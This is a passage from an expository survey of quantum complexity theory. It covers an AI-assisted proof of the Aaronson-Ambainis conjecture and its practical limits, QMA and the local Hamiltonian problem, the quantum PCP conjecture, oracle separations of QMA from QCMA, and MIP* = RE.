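Turturean chose the problem and built the software in which many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model worked together. The instances searched the literature, proposed and tested ideas, and supervised one another. The first complete proof appeared on the third day with an exponent of 22, which two later improvements lowered to 11 and then to the final 7. The model also wrote the first draft of the paper, which Turturean edited and takes responsibility for. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, citing TechCrunch, identifies the model as Fable 5.2.

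The model had published work to build on, including the bound by Agarwal and Ben-David and a lemma about rearrangements that David Reimer proved in 2000. Three researchers at Stony Brook University were also close. They had spent four months on the problem with the help of ChatGPT and had similar ideas, but no equivalent of the certificate inequality. After seeing it, they wrote a proof a few pages long. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, consider a promise that a fraction δ of all inputs satisfy. They show that if a quantum algorithm needs T queries, a classical one can answer correctly on all but a fraction ε of those inputs with a constant times T^6/(εδ)² queries.

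### How far others have checked it

Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted the proofs of the main theorem and of a version stated in Aaronson and Ambainis's original terms. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), two independent implementations of Lean repeated the check and found no gaps or added assumptions. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the published conjecture, so a person has to compare them. Lean also did not check the paper's text, and no journal had reviewed the paper when Infobae reported on it on 7 November.

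The two papers of 10 November make a mismatch unlikely, because both groups stated the conjecture themselves and wrote proofs that people can read. The papers are not fully independent confirmation, because both use Turturean's central inequality and the same determinant idea. According to UA.News, Aaronson does not fully understand the proof but considers it correct. The case for this proof is much stronger than it was for Keller and Klein's, which only human readers had checked.

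### What "polynomial" costs

Putting the bound (Var(p)/d)^7 into the simulation gives at most

(4T)^8 ε^(−14) δ^(−8)

classical queries. For a single quantum query, with ε = δ = 0.1, this is 4^8 × 10^14 × 10^8, or about 6.6 × 10^26. At a billion queries per second, that would take 21 billion years.

Much of this comes from simplifying the theorem's bound to a shorter formula. The table also gives the results from the full bound and from an older bound by Defant, Mastyło and Pérez that is exponential in the degree.

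| Quantum queries T | Older bound | Turturean's tidy formula | Turturean's full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^11 | 6.6 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| 10 | 9 × 10^47 | 6.6 × 10^34 | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| 100 | about 10^366 | 6.6 × 10^42 | 1.8 × 10^28 |

For one query the older bound is the best of the three, and polynomial growth becomes an advantage only as T increases. Even 1.8 × 10^14 queries help only if the input is longer than about 22 terabytes, because a classical computer could read all of a shorter input with fewer queries. These figures are upper limits, and the number of queries needed may be far lower. Turturean does not know the best exponents, but he shows that the exponent of the variance cannot be below 2.

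The theorem also doesn't limit running time, as Swayne (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The simulation uses few queries, but finding the most influential variable may take an enormous calculation. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the result does not change how people build quantum computers and rules out a kind of speedup most experts did not believe in.

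### Random inputs and random oracles

The theorem does not rule out the speedup from Simon's algorithm, because the inputs that satisfy the algorithm's promise are few enough to fall within the small fraction where the simulation may fail. The result also holds when each bit is 1 with a fixed probability other than one half, or when a fixed share of the bits are 1, because Girish and colleagues had shown that these versions of the conjecture are equivalent to the original.

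Fortnow and Rogers had asked whether BPP and BQP differ relative to a random oracle, and this is still open. The proof shows why the question is hard. The calculation that picks each variable is a kind of counting, so it would be fast if ordinary computers could solve #P problems in polynomial time. Classical computers could then match quantum ones on most inputs relative to almost every random oracle. Proving that they cannot would therefore also prove that P differs from P with a #P oracle, which is a major open problem.

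Blanc and colleagues strengthened this in August 2026 by showing that, if the conjecture is true, such a proof would also show that quantum computers beat classical ones on promise problems with no oracle. Theorists already knew that if BPP and BQP differ without an oracle, they differ relative to a random one. Results relative to random oracles were misleading for interactive proofs, but for BPP and BQP, the questions with and without a random oracle are now nearly equivalent, assuming the conjecture. The remaining gap comes from the differences between most inputs and all inputs, and between problems with and without a promise.

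### A search problem with an exponential advantage

The conjecture concerns problems with yes-or-no answers. The corresponding claim is false for search problems, where the algorithm must output a whole string. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed this in 2022 with a problem about a random oracle that a quantum computer solves with polynomially many queries, while every classical algorithm needs exponentially many.

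Their problem uses an error-correcting code, a fixed collection of strings ("codewords"), any two of which differ in many places. For each position and each symbol that could stand there, the oracle gives a random bit. The task is to find a codeword of m symbols for which all m bits are 1. Checking an answer takes m queries. A given codeword passes with probability 2^−m, but the code is large enough that many codewords pass.

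The quantum algorithm prepares one superposition of all codewords and another of all strings that pass the oracle's tests. The second is easy to build one position at a time, because about half the symbols pass at each position. The algorithm then has to multiply the two amplitudes of each string, so that only codewords that pass the tests remain. A Fourier transform turns this multiplication into adding random errors to the codewords of a related code. A decoding procedure identifies the errors, which lets the algorithm erase its leftover data. Transforming back gives a superposition of correct answers, which the algorithm measures.

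A classical algorithm has to query symbols one by one. Yamakawa and Zhandry chose a code for which, whichever manageable set of symbols it queries, relatively few codewords have most of their symbols in that set, and each of these codewords is very unlikely to pass.

This is compatible with Turturean's theorem. For most oracles, a classical algorithm can estimate the probability that any single bit of the quantum computer's output is 1. But to produce a whole answer bit by bit, it would need the probability of each possible beginning of the answer. After k bits this may be as small as 2^−k, so ε would have to be smaller still, and the number of queries in the bound would grow exponentially with k. The quantum advantage depends on the code, which is part of the question, and not on a pattern in the oracle's data, which are random.

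## Quantum proofs and the difficulty of finding ground states

QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP. A quantum computer checks the proof, which can be a quantum state. The best-known problem in QMA comes from physics and is to determine how low the energy of a system of interacting particles can be.

### A proof that is a quantum state

QMA stands for "quantum Merlin–Arthur". Merlin, the prover, has unlimited computing power but may lie. Arthur, the verifier, has a quantum computer and polynomial time. Aharonov and Naveh, in *Quantum NP*, define the class by two conditions on the verifier's circuit, which receives an input x and a proof:

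- Completeness: if the answer for x is "yes", some quantum state of polynomially many qubits makes the circuit accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the answer is "no", every such state makes the circuit accept with probability at most 1/3.

QCMA has the same definition except that the proof is an ordinary bit string.

Watrous gives an example of a problem in QMA that nobody has placed in NP. The input is a list of elements that generate a group H, a set closed under multiplication and inverses, and the prover must show that another element g is not in H. H may have exponentially many members, so a list of them would be too long. The quantum proof is the equal superposition of all members of H. If g is in H, multiplying every member by g only rearranges them, so the state stays the same. If g is not in H, the multiplication gives a state that shares no strings with the original,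 and interference reveals the change. The verifier also multiplies by random members of H to check that the prover sent a state with the right symmetry.

Reducing the error is harder than for BQP, because a measurement changes the proof and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. The verifier can ask for many copies of the proof. A dishonest prover may entangle them, but this doesn't help. Whatever the results of the earlier tests, the next copy is still in some state, and when the answer is "no" the circuit accepts every state with probability at most 1/3. Chris Marriott and Watrous later found a way to reuse a single copy.

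Their method gives an upper bound on QMA. Once the error is small enough, the verifier can test a random state instead of the prover's proof. For a ten-qubit proof, the circuit then accepts with probability at least 1/2,048 if the answer is "yes" and at most 1/4,096 if it is "no". The difference shrinks exponentially as the proof gets longer, but a PP machine can still detect it. So BQP ⊆ QCMA ⊆ QMA ⊆ PP.

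### Energy as a set of constraints

A Hamiltonian is a matrix that describes a system's energy. Its smallest eigenvalue is the lowest possible energy, and a state with that energy is a ground state. A Hamiltonian is k-local if it is a sum of terms that each involve at most k particles. In the local Hamiltonian problem, the input is a list of such terms on n qubits, each with energies between 0 and 1, and two numbers a and b, where b exceeds a by at least 1 divided by a polynomial in n. The task is to decide whether the lowest total energy is below a or above b, given a promise that one of these holds.

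Satisfiability is a special case. The clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" fails only for the values 001, so it becomes a term that gives 001 an energy of 1 and the other seven combinations an energy of 0. The total energy of a bit string is then the number of clauses it violates. Quantum terms can conflict in ways that clauses cannot. One term may have its lowest energy when a qubit is 0, and another when the same qubit is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The state with the lowest total energy may entangle all n qubits, and writing it down could take 2^n amplitudes.

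The problem is in QMA because the prover can send the ground state. The verifier picks one of the r terms at random and performs a measurement that finds a violation with probability equal to that term's energy. For a state with total energy E, the chance of a violation is E/r. This chance therefore differs by at least (b − a)/r between "yes" and "no" cases, and polynomially many repetitions can tell the cases apart.

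### Kitaev's theorem

In 1999 Kitaev proved that the 5-local Hamiltonian problem is QMA-complete. His proof follows the approach of the Cook–Levin theorem, which established in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-complete. Cook and Levin represent a computer's run as a table with one row per step. Three neighbouring cells determine the cell below the middle one, so small clauses can check every cell, as well as the input and the final answer. All the clauses can be satisfied together exactly when some proof makes the computer accept.

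A quantum version can't simply list the states after each step. Suppose one gate does nothing, so the verifier only has to confirm that two successive states are equal, but it can look at only five qubits at a time. The first state might have amplitude 1/√2 on 00…0 and 1/√2 on 11…1, and the second might be the same except for a minus sign on 11…1. These states are perfectly distinguishable, yet they look identical even to someone who examines all but one of their qubits.

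Kitaev's solution, inspired by an idea of Feynman's, is to ask for a superposition of all the steps, called the history state:

(ψ₀⊗|0⟩ + ψ₁⊗|1⟩ + … + ψ_T⊗|T⟩) / √(T + 1).

Here ψ_t is the state after t gates, and |t⟩ is the state of a separate clock register that holds t. The clock makes local checks possible. If there are only two steps, applying a Hadamard gate to the clock and then measuring it always gives 0 when ψ₀ and ψ₁ are equal, but gives 1 half the time when they are perfectly distinguishable.

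Kitaev's Hamiltonian has three kinds of penalty:

- Input terms add energy if the clock reads 0 and an input bit is wrong. They leave the proof's qubits free.
- Output terms add energy if the clock reads T and the circuit's answer is "reject".
- Propagation terms compare each step with the one before. The term for step t adds half the squared distance between the part of the state at time t and the result of applying gate t to the part at time t − 1.

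A history state that correctly records the circuit's computation has no input or propagation energy. If the circuit accepts with probability 1 − ε, the output energy is at most ε, so the total energy is close to 0 when the answer is "yes".

When the answer is "no", every assignment violates at least one clause of the formula, but the energy can be any small positive number. A dishonest prover can begin with the correct input, turn the state slightly away from the true computation at each step, and end with "accept". Spreading a quarter turn over T steps gives a total energy of only about 1.2/T², or roughly a millionth for 1,000 gates. Kitaev therefore had to show that no way of cheating makes the energy exponentially small.

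In Aharonov and Naveh's version of the proof, every state has energy at least 1/(4(T + 1)³) when the answer is "no". For 1,000 gates this is about 2.5 × 10^−10, while their threshold for "yes" is 10^−30. The bound is a product of two factors. The first, 1/(2(T + 1)²), is a lower bound on the energy of any state that breaks the propagation rules completely. It comes from mathematically undoing the gates, so that the propagation terms describe a random walk along the clock readings, and then using the speed at which the walk spreads. The second, 1/(2(T + 1)), measures how far the states with correct propagation are from those with the correct input and output.

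A binary clock has about log₂ T qubits, and each term would have to act on all of them. Kitaev instead uses T clock qubits and represents time t as t ones followed by zeros. *Quantum Computing* (2019), a set of lecture notes, explains that three clock qubits are then enough to identify a step. A term for a two-qubit gate therefore acts on five qubits in total. Further terms penalize clock states in which a 0 is followed by a 1.

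### From five-body terms to pairs and chains

Most forces in nature act between pairs of particles, so physicists had reason to ask whether five-body terms were essential. Theorists have since shown that much simpler systems are also QMA-complete:

| Particles | Most particles per term | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits in any arrangement | 5 | 1999 |
| Qubits in any arrangement | 3 | 2003 |
| Qubits in any arrangement | 2 | 2004 |
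| Qubits on a flat grid, neighbours only | 2 | 2005 |
| 12-state particles on a line, neighbours only | 2 | 2007 |
| 8-state particles on a line, neighbours only | 2 | 2013 |
| Qubits, with every term identical | 3 | 2026 |

Kempe, Kitaev and Regev (2008), in *The Complexity of the Local Hamiltonian Problem*, gave two proofs for the case where each term involves at most a pair of particles. One uses strong terms to penalize every state outside a chosen set, so that the lowest energy is nearly what the remaining, weaker terms would give if only states in that set existed. For example, if the weaker terms can contribute at most 10 units of energy and the penalty is at least 820, the two energies differ by at most 1/8. Terms restricted in this way can act like interactions among more particles than any of them involves.

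The result for a line is surprising because the classical version is easy. A computer can work along a chain of ordinary variables, storing only the best energy so far for each value of the last one. Quantum chains can encode a computation in entanglement, and *The Local Hamiltonian problem on a line with eight states is QMA-complete* (2013) shows that eight states per particle are enough. But in 2013 Zeph Landau, Vazirani and Thomas Vidick gave a polynomial-time classical algorithm for chains whose ground state lies at least a fixed amount of energy below every other state. Kitaev-type chains fall outside this class because their energy gap shrinks as the computation gets longer.

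In *The Complexity of Single-Interaction Hamiltonians*, Hecker (2026) shows that the ground-state problem remains QMA-complete even when every term is the same interaction with the same strength, and only the list of which qubits interact varies between inputs. The difficulty therefore does not depend on the freedom to choose a different force for each group of particles.

### Density functional theory and the spectral gap

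Chemists usually avoid handling the full quantum state of a molecule's electrons. Density functional theory, which Pierre Hohenberg, Walter Kohn and Lu Sham developed in the 1960s, instead works with the electron density, a single number at each point in space. It relies on a universal functional, a rule that assigns to each density the lowest possible sum of the electrons' kinetic energy and mutual repulsion. Adding the effect of the atomic nuclei and minimizing over densities would give the exact ground-state energy. Nobody knows a practical formula for the functional, so chemists use approximations.

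In *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, Schuch and Verstraete (2007) explained why an exact formula for the universal functional is so hard to find. They showed that electrons in suitable magnetic fields can encode any problem in QMA. A fast way to compute the functional to polynomial accuracy would solve all these problems through an ordinary minimization over densities. This would imply QMA = P, and therefore P = NP. Researchers can still look for better approximations, but almost certainly no efficient formula works for every density.

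Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved a different kind of limit in 2015. They studied square grids of identical particles in which the same short-range interactions repeat everywhere. The spectral gap of such a system is the difference between its ground-state energy and the next energy level, and it affects, among other things, how a material behaves near absolute zero. They showed that no algorithm can decide, for every such interaction, whether the gap stays open or closes as the grid grows toward infinite size.

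The proof that the spectral gap problem is undecidable uses systems whose ground state contains a history state of a Turing machine. A pattern of tiles that never repeats gives the machine areas of every size to run in, and whether the machine halts determines whether there is a gap. The theorem concerns infinite grids of particles with a very large number of states. A computer can always find the gap of a finite grid, given enough time, but a trend seen on grids of increasing size may reverse at a size that nobody can calculate in advance.

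### What a chemist can conclude

Quantum computers can efficiently simulate how a system changes over time, as Feynman wanted, but because the ground-state energy problem is QMA-complete, they can't efficiently solve it for every system unless BQP equals QMA. The proofs rely on systems built to imitate a circuit, so they do not show that the problem is hard for water, a drug molecule or a typical magnet. If a system's ground state were too hard for any quantum computer to find, cooling the system would presumably not reach it either, so the material would stay in a higher-energy state and the ground state would matter less to an experimenter.

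*Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) comes closer to chemistry by dropping the specially chosen magnetic fields, although the set of orbitals that electrons may occupy is part of the input. It also notes that nobody knows whether the universal functional in Schuch and Verstraete's theorem is still hard to compute when the densities are limited to those in ground states of electrons without those fields.

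Chemists also often have a rough version of the ground state from classical approximations. In the guided version of the problem, the input includes a description of a state that overlaps with the ground state, which lets a quantum computer find the energy in polynomial time. Hecker shows that this version is BQP-complete even if the overlap is nearly perfect and every term is identical. A classical method that handled all such cases would make quantum computers unnecessary for every problem in BQP. A classical method may still be good enough for a particular molecule, but only calculations and experiments can settle that.

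### The quantum PCP conjecture

Kitaev's proof establishes hardness only for extremely accurate estimates of the energy. The classical PCP theorem of 1992 shows that satisfiability remains hard even when a rough answer is enough. It is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every setting of the variables violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. The quantum PCP conjecture states that the local Hamiltonian problem remains QMA-complete even when the difference between a and b is a fixed fraction of the number of terms. Theorists already know that this version is NP-hard. If the conjecture is true, the ground-state energy of some systems is hard to estimate even when the allowed error is as large as the heat they hold at a fixed temperature.

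Evidence against the quantum PCP conjecture comes from systems in which each particle interacts with many others. A particle cannot be strongly entangled with all its neighbours at once, so a state without entanglement often has nearly the right energy. Such a state has a short written description, which would serve as an NP proof. Fernando Brandão and Aram Harrow used this idea in 2013 to show that parallel repetition, the simplest classical way of widening the gap, cannot work for QMA-hard systems unless QMA equals NP or the conjecture is false.

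The NLTS theorem ("no low-energy trivial states") removed one way to refute the quantum PCP conjecture. A trivial state is one that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can prepare. After three layers of two-qubit gates, for example, any pair of qubits depends on at most 16 starting qubits, so an ordinary computer can calculate the energy of each two-body term. If every system had a trivial state with low energy, a description of the circuit that prepares it would be a written proof that the system has a low-energy state, and the conjecture could hold only if QMA equalled NP.

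Around 2013, Michael Freedman and Matthew Hastings conjectured that some systems have no low-energy states that a shallow quantum circuit can prepare. Anurag Anshu, Nikolas Breuckmann and Chinmay Nirkhe proved this in 2022, using newly discovered quantum error-correcting codes. In their systems of n qubits, every state whose energy is below a fixed fraction of the maximum needs a circuit whose depth grows at least as fast as log n. The quantum PCP conjecture implies this theorem unless QMA equals NP, but the theorem is far from enough to prove the conjecture. The ground states in this construction also have classical proofs, because Gottesman and Knill showed how to describe states of this kind with a short table of bits.

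A proof of the quantum PCP conjecture would probably require gap amplification, a procedure that turns small violations into large ones without increasing the number of particles in each term. Classical methods store copies of many old variables in each new variable, so each check covers more clauses. Nobody can copy a quantum proof this way, and a small part of a highly entangled state may contain almost no information about the whole.

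*Gap Amplification for Local Hamiltonians with Combinatorial Soundness* (Bafna, Nguyen and Zhang, October 2026) proposed a way round this obstacle that spreads only the classical record of which terms the quantum proof violates, without copying the proof itself. Many parties in a sparse network share the quantum state in encrypted pieces, compute the violations together and pass the results on. The procedure then turns this protocol into a new Hamiltonian whose terms each involve two particles.

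If the original lowest energy is zero, the new one is almost zero. If it is not, each state violates a larger fraction of the new terms, by a factor of a power of log n, up to a limit that falls extremely slowly. However, this counts a term as violated even if its energy is tiny, while the conjecture requires the average energy to be large. A state with an energy of 0.001 on every term violates all of them, yet its average energy is only 0.001. The new particles also have far more than two possible states, and the classical step that would reduce this number has no known quantum version. Bafna and colleagues still consider their result the first workable template for this kind of amplification, but they do not claim that a proof of the conjecture is near.

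### Whether a written proof would do

Aharonov and Naveh also asked whether QCMA is smaller than QMA, which would mean that some facts have short quantum proofs but no short written ones. An outright proof is beyond current methods, as it is for BPP and BQP, so theorists looked instead for an oracle that would separate the two classes.

In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg found a quantum oracle, a black box that applies a unitary operation instead of answering questions about bits. The box either does nothing or flips the sign of one secret random n-qubit state. The secret state is a quantum proof that the box does something. They showed that with a written proof of m bits, the verifier still needs on the order of √(2^n/m) queries. For 100 qubits and a million-bit proof, that is about 10^12 queries.

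This result left room for doubt because it depends on a random quantum state having no short description. A written proof only has to settle a yes-or-no question, and it might do so without describing the quantum proof. For example, Aaronson and Kuperberg also showed that a written proof is enough for group non-membership if a plausible conjecture about groups holds. When Aaronson listed open problems about queries in 2021, the first was to find a classical oracle that separates QMA from QCMA.

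Bostanci, Haferkamp and colleagues found such an oracle in *Separating QMA from QCMA with a classical oracle* (November 2025). Their oracle answers whether a given n-bit string belongs to a set S or to a set U. The problem is to decide whether there is a quantum state that lies almost entirely on strings in S and, after a Hadamard gate on every qubit, almost entirely on strings in U. The prover sends that state, and the verifier checks it against S, applies the Hadamard gates and checks it against U.

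To rule out written proofs, Bostanci and colleagues used the fact that a verifier can read a written proof as often as it likes. Suppose a q-bit proof w lets a verifier decide the question with t queries to S. They run the verifier with w but replace S with an empty set. The correct answer is now "no", so the verifier's output must change, and by the hybrid argument some of its queries must be to members of S. Stopping at a random query and measuring it gives a member of S with probability about 1/t². They add that string to the fake set and run the verifier again with the same w. They chose S so that the correct answer for its small subsets is also "no", so the measurement may now give a new member.

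After v rounds, this yields v members of S with probability about t^(−2v), without ever querying S. Guessing w at random multiplies this probability by 2^−q, however large v is. Suppose n = 200, S has about a million members, t = 1,000 and q = 1,000. Ignoring constant factors, the chance of finding eight members is then about 10^−349. Even an algorithm that could query S directly would have a chance of only about 10^−386. A working written proof would therefore make queries to U more useful for finding members of S than queries to S itself. Most of the paper proves that queries to U cannot help that much. A quantum proof leads to no such contradiction, because measuring it uses it up.

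Bostanci, Huang and Vinod Vaikuntanathan then gave a simpler proof, based on the code problem of Yamakawa and Zhandry. The oracle marks either at least 2^λ strings or at most 2^(λ−1), and a decoder turns a quantum proof into one string. When many strings are marked, a good proof makes the decoder output a marked one almost certainly. When few are marked, the decoder outputs a marked one with probability at most 1/2, because no quantum state makes any particular string appear with probability above 2^−λ.

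Wang (2026) points out in *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* that both oracle problems are in AM, so a written proof is enough after a random challenge. In November 2026 Wang and, independently, Cakan (2026), in *Classical Oracle Separation of QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy and Quantum Cryptography*, addressed this. They built oracles relative to which QMA is not contained in the QCMA hierarchy, a series of classes in which each verifier can call on a solver for problems in the level below. Each also found an oracle relative to which P equals QCMA but QMA is larger.

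Wang, who used GPT-6 Astra for some of the proof techniques, fixes most of the oracle's bits at random. This almost always makes the acceptance probability of a quantum algorithm with few queries simple enough for a classical algorithm to estimate with very few queries. The estimate holds for every setting of the remaining bits, whereas Turturean's theorem covers only most inputs. Cakan shows that public-key quantum money, which anyone can check but nobody can forge, can exist relative to an oracle with P = QCMA. In that setting, a quantum computer that stores no quantum states between tasks has no advantage over a classical one, and the money's security comes entirely from quantum states that people can hold but not copy.

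## Interactive proofs with entangled provers

In NP and QMA, the prover sends one message and the verifier checks it. An interactive proof also lets the verifier ask questions, which makes many more claims checkable. Two provers who share entanglement can convince a polynomial-time verifier that a program eventually halts, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. This theorem, announced in January 2020, also answered a 1976 question in pure mathematics.

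### One prover and random questions

*MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates interactive proofs with two graphs that a prover claims are different even after relabelling. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair. But the verifier can pick one of the graphs by a secret coin toss, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which graph it was. If the graphs differ, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell. If they match, the shuffled graph gives no information about the coin toss, so any answer is right with probability 1/2. A cheating prover has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

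The questions have to be unpredictable, because a prover who knew them in advance could write out the whole conversation as an ordinary NP proof. With random questions, interactive proofs work for every problem in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE).

Watrous introduced the quantum version, QIP, in which the verifier has a quantum computer and the messages are quantum states. He and Kitaev proved in 2000 that three messages are enough for every problem in QIP. Classical proofs with a fixed number of messages can handle only the problems in AM, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if AM contained PSPACE, so quantum messages appear to reduce the number of rounds needed. They don't extend the range of problems, since Rahul Jain, Zhengfeng Ji, Sarvagya Upadhyay and Watrous proved in 2009 that QIP = PSPACE.

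Their proof expresses the prover's best chance of success as a semidefinite program whose matrices have exponentially many rows. They found a way to approximate its value in polynomial time using exponentially many processors in parallel. A single processor can reproduce such a calculation in polynomial memory by recomputing intermediate values whenever it needs them.

### Two provers

A verifier can check more by questioning two provers than by questioning one, if the provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions arrive. Suppose they claim that a graph's vertices can be split into two groups so that at least 90% of the edges run between the groups, and the verifier is promised that if this is false, no split achieves more than 60%. The verifier picks a random edge and sends each prover one of its two endpoints, choosing separately for each, so both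 may receive the same vertex. Each prover replies with a group for its vertex. The verifier accepts if the replies agree for the same vertex and differ for different vertices.

Honest provers pass at least 95% of the time, because they always pass when they get the same vertex and pass on at least 90% of edges otherwise. If the claim is false, provers pass at most 90% of the time. Neither prover knows which vertex the other received, so their replies must nearly match a single split of the whole graph.

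The verifier handles only two vertex names, so if a compact circuit describes a graph with 2^100 vertices, each question is only 100 bits long. In 1991 László Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two-prover interactive proofs work for exactly the problems in NEXP, whose written proofs may be exponentially long. The class of problems with such interactive proofs is called MIP, so MIP = NEXP. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) lists the quantum-message version of MIP as equal to MIP, so quantum messages alone make no difference here either.

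All this assumes that each prover's reply depends only on the question and on information the two shared beforehand, such as a list of random bits. Provers who share entangled qubits can break that assumption.

### The CHSH game

The simplest example is a game named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published the inequality behind it in 1969. A referee sends a random bit x to Alice and a random bit y to Bob, and each replies with a bit. To win, their replies must differ if x and y are both 1 and agree otherwise.

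Without entanglement, Alice and Bob can win at most 75% of the time. Three of the four question pairs require equal replies, and if Alice and Bob use fixed replies that satisfy all three, their replies to the fourth pair are also equal, which loses. Shared random bits don't raise this limit, because they only let Alice and Bob choose among fixed strategies.

Entangled provers can share a pair of qubits with amplitude 1/√2 on 00 and 1/√2 on 11. Each prover measures one qubit at a chosen angle, and the probability that their results agree is the squared cosine of the difference between the angles.

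| x, y | Alice's angle | Bob's angle | Difference | Replies must | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | agree | 85.4% |
| 0, 1 | 0° | −22.5° | 22.5° | agree | 85.4% |
| 1, 0 | 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | agree | 85.4% |
| 1, 1 | 45° | −22.5° | 67.5° | differ | 85.4% |

Neither player learns anything about the other's question, because each player's own results are always evenly random. In 2015 physicists in Delft played the game with two electrons 1.3 kilometres apart and won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80%. Players without entanglement would win at least that many about 4% of the time.

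No quantum strategy does better than 85.4%, and the proof also shows what a top score certifies. Replace the replies 0 and 1 by +1 and −1, and write A₀, A₁, B₀ and B₁ for the matrices that describe Alice's and Bob's measurements. The chance of winning is 1/2 + S/8, where S is the average value of A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁. Multiplying out the squares confirms that

2√2 − (A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁) = [(A₀ − (B₀ + B₁)/√2)² + (A₁ − (B₀ − B₁)/√2)²] / √2.

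A square never has a negative average, so S is at most 2√2 and the players win at most 85.4% of the time. If they reach this maximum, both squares must average zero. A₀ then acts on the shared state exactly as (B₀ + B₁)/√2 does, and A₁ as (B₀ − B₁)/√2 does. It follows that A₀A₁ = −A₁A₀ on that state, so swapping the order of Alice's two measurements reverses the sign of their product. Measurements of one qubit at 0° and 45° have this property, and any other system that has it consists of such a qubit plus extra parts that play no role. The same holds for Bob, and only the entangled pair described above makes their measurements match as required.

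A referee who knows nothing about how the devices work can thus identify their quantum state from their replies alone. Theorists call this self-testing. It tolerates small errors. If the score is ε below the maximum, the state's distance from the ideal one is at most a constant times √ε.

### Making the players choose their own questions

MIP* is the class of problems that have proofs like those in MIP when the provers may share any finite amount of entanglement. Entanglement can help cheating provers as well as honest ones, so it was not obvious whether MIP* would be larger or smaller than MIP. Tsuyoshi Ito and Vidick proved in 2012 that the known proofs for NEXP still work when the provers share entanglement. In 2019 Anand Natarajan and John Wright showed that MIP* also contains NEEXP, whose written proofs may be doubly exponentially long. For a 10-bit input, that can mean a length of 2^(2^10),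 a number with 309 digits. NEEXP is larger than NEXP, so provers with entanglement can prove strictly more than provers without it. This separation is unconditional, while no unconditional separation between BPP and BQP is known.

Scaling up the proof system for NEXP to handle NEEXP makes the questions exponentially long, so a polynomial-time verifier can't write them down. Natarajan and Wright have the players, Alice and Bob, produce the questions themselves. The verifier forces them to do this honestly by using a form of self-testing that certifies a huge number of entangled qubits with short questions. When Alice and Bob measure matching qubits, they get the same random bits, from which each computes a question. Alice must not learn the bits that matter only for Bob's question, so the verifier has her apply a Hadamard gate to those qubits before measuring them, which destroys that information.

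Ji and four colleagues, including Natarajan and Wright, turned this idea into a procedure they could apply repeatedly. After the players have chosen their own questions, their answers are still too long, so the players encode them along with a proof that the original verifier would have accepted. The new verifier can check this encoding by reading it in a few places. These steps narrow the gap between games the players can always win and games they can win at most half the time, and the verifier restores the gap by playing many copies at once.

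The procedure takes a numbered family of games and turns game 2^n, whose verifier needs time polynomial in 2^n, into a compressed game whose verifier needs time polynomial in n. If the players can win the original game with certainty, they can also win the compressed one with certainty. If they can't win the original with probability above 1/2, they can't do so in the compressed game either. Winning the compressed game with probability at least 1/2 requires at least as much entanglement as winning the original with that probability, and always at least an amount that grows rapidly with n.

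### A game for every program

Ji and colleagues use compression to build a family of games for any program. In game n, the verifier first runs the program for n steps. If the program halts, the verifier accepts any answers. Otherwise the verifier plays the compressed version of game 2^n from the same family. The family can be defined in terms of itself because a standard result of computability theory lets a program use its own description.

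Suppose the program halts after 10,000 steps. Game 1 leads to game 2, then to games 4, 16 and 65,536. In game 65,536 the verifier would see the program halt, so the players can win that game with certainty. Compression preserves this ability, so they can also win game 1 with certainty, even though its verifier runs the program for only one step.

If the program never halts, each game leads to a larger one. To win game 1 with probability above 1/2, the players would need at least as much entanglement as for games 2, 4, 16 and so on, and these amounts grow without limit, so no finite amount is enough.

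The halting problem is complete for RE, the class of problems for which some program eventually confirms every "yes" answer but may run forever when the answer is "no". MIP* therefore contains RE. Conversely, a program can search through ever larger entangled states and ever finer measurements until it finds a strategy that wins often enough, so RE contains MIP*. Together, these containments give MIP* = RE.

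Nobody can use this theorem to solve the halting problem, because the provers have unlimited computing power and the verifier only learns that a program halts, never that it runs forever. *MIPco=coRE* (Lin, 2025) later gave a proof that does not need to track the amount of entanglement.

### A mistake and its repair

The first version of the proof relied on an earlier theorem by Vidick about the low-degree test, a standard way to check long encoded answers. The verifier asks one player for the value of a polynomial at a random point and the other for its values along a line through that point. Without entanglement, players who usually give matching answers must be using nearly the same low-degree polynomial throughout. Vidick had argued that this also holds for entangled players, but a mistake was found in his proof later in 2020.

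Ji and colleagues replaced the test with one that limits the degree in each variable separately. They proved that entangled players cannot cheat in the new test and used it to reprove the theorem. In 2026 they used language models to write a formal proof of the main result in Lean. The Lean proof differs slightly from the published one. It uses a more general theorem about repeated games, which OpenAI had announced that summer.

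In the same line of work, Natarajan and Vidick announced a proof of a version of the quantum PCP conjecture for games in 2018, but a separate error invalidated it. Sun and Vidick write in *Quantum Interactive Oracle Proofs* (2026) that nobody yet knows how to construct such games for QMA.

### Tsirelson's problem and Connes's conjecture

Physicists describe two separated laboratories in two ways. In the usual model, Alice and Bob each have their own quantum system, and the two systems may be entangled. In the commuting model, they share one system, and the order of their measurements must make no difference. The models are equivalent for systems of finite size. The mathematician Boris Tsirelson claimed in the 1990s that the models always give the same probabilities, at least approximately, but others noticed that he had no proof. The question of whether they do became known as Tsirelson's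 problem.

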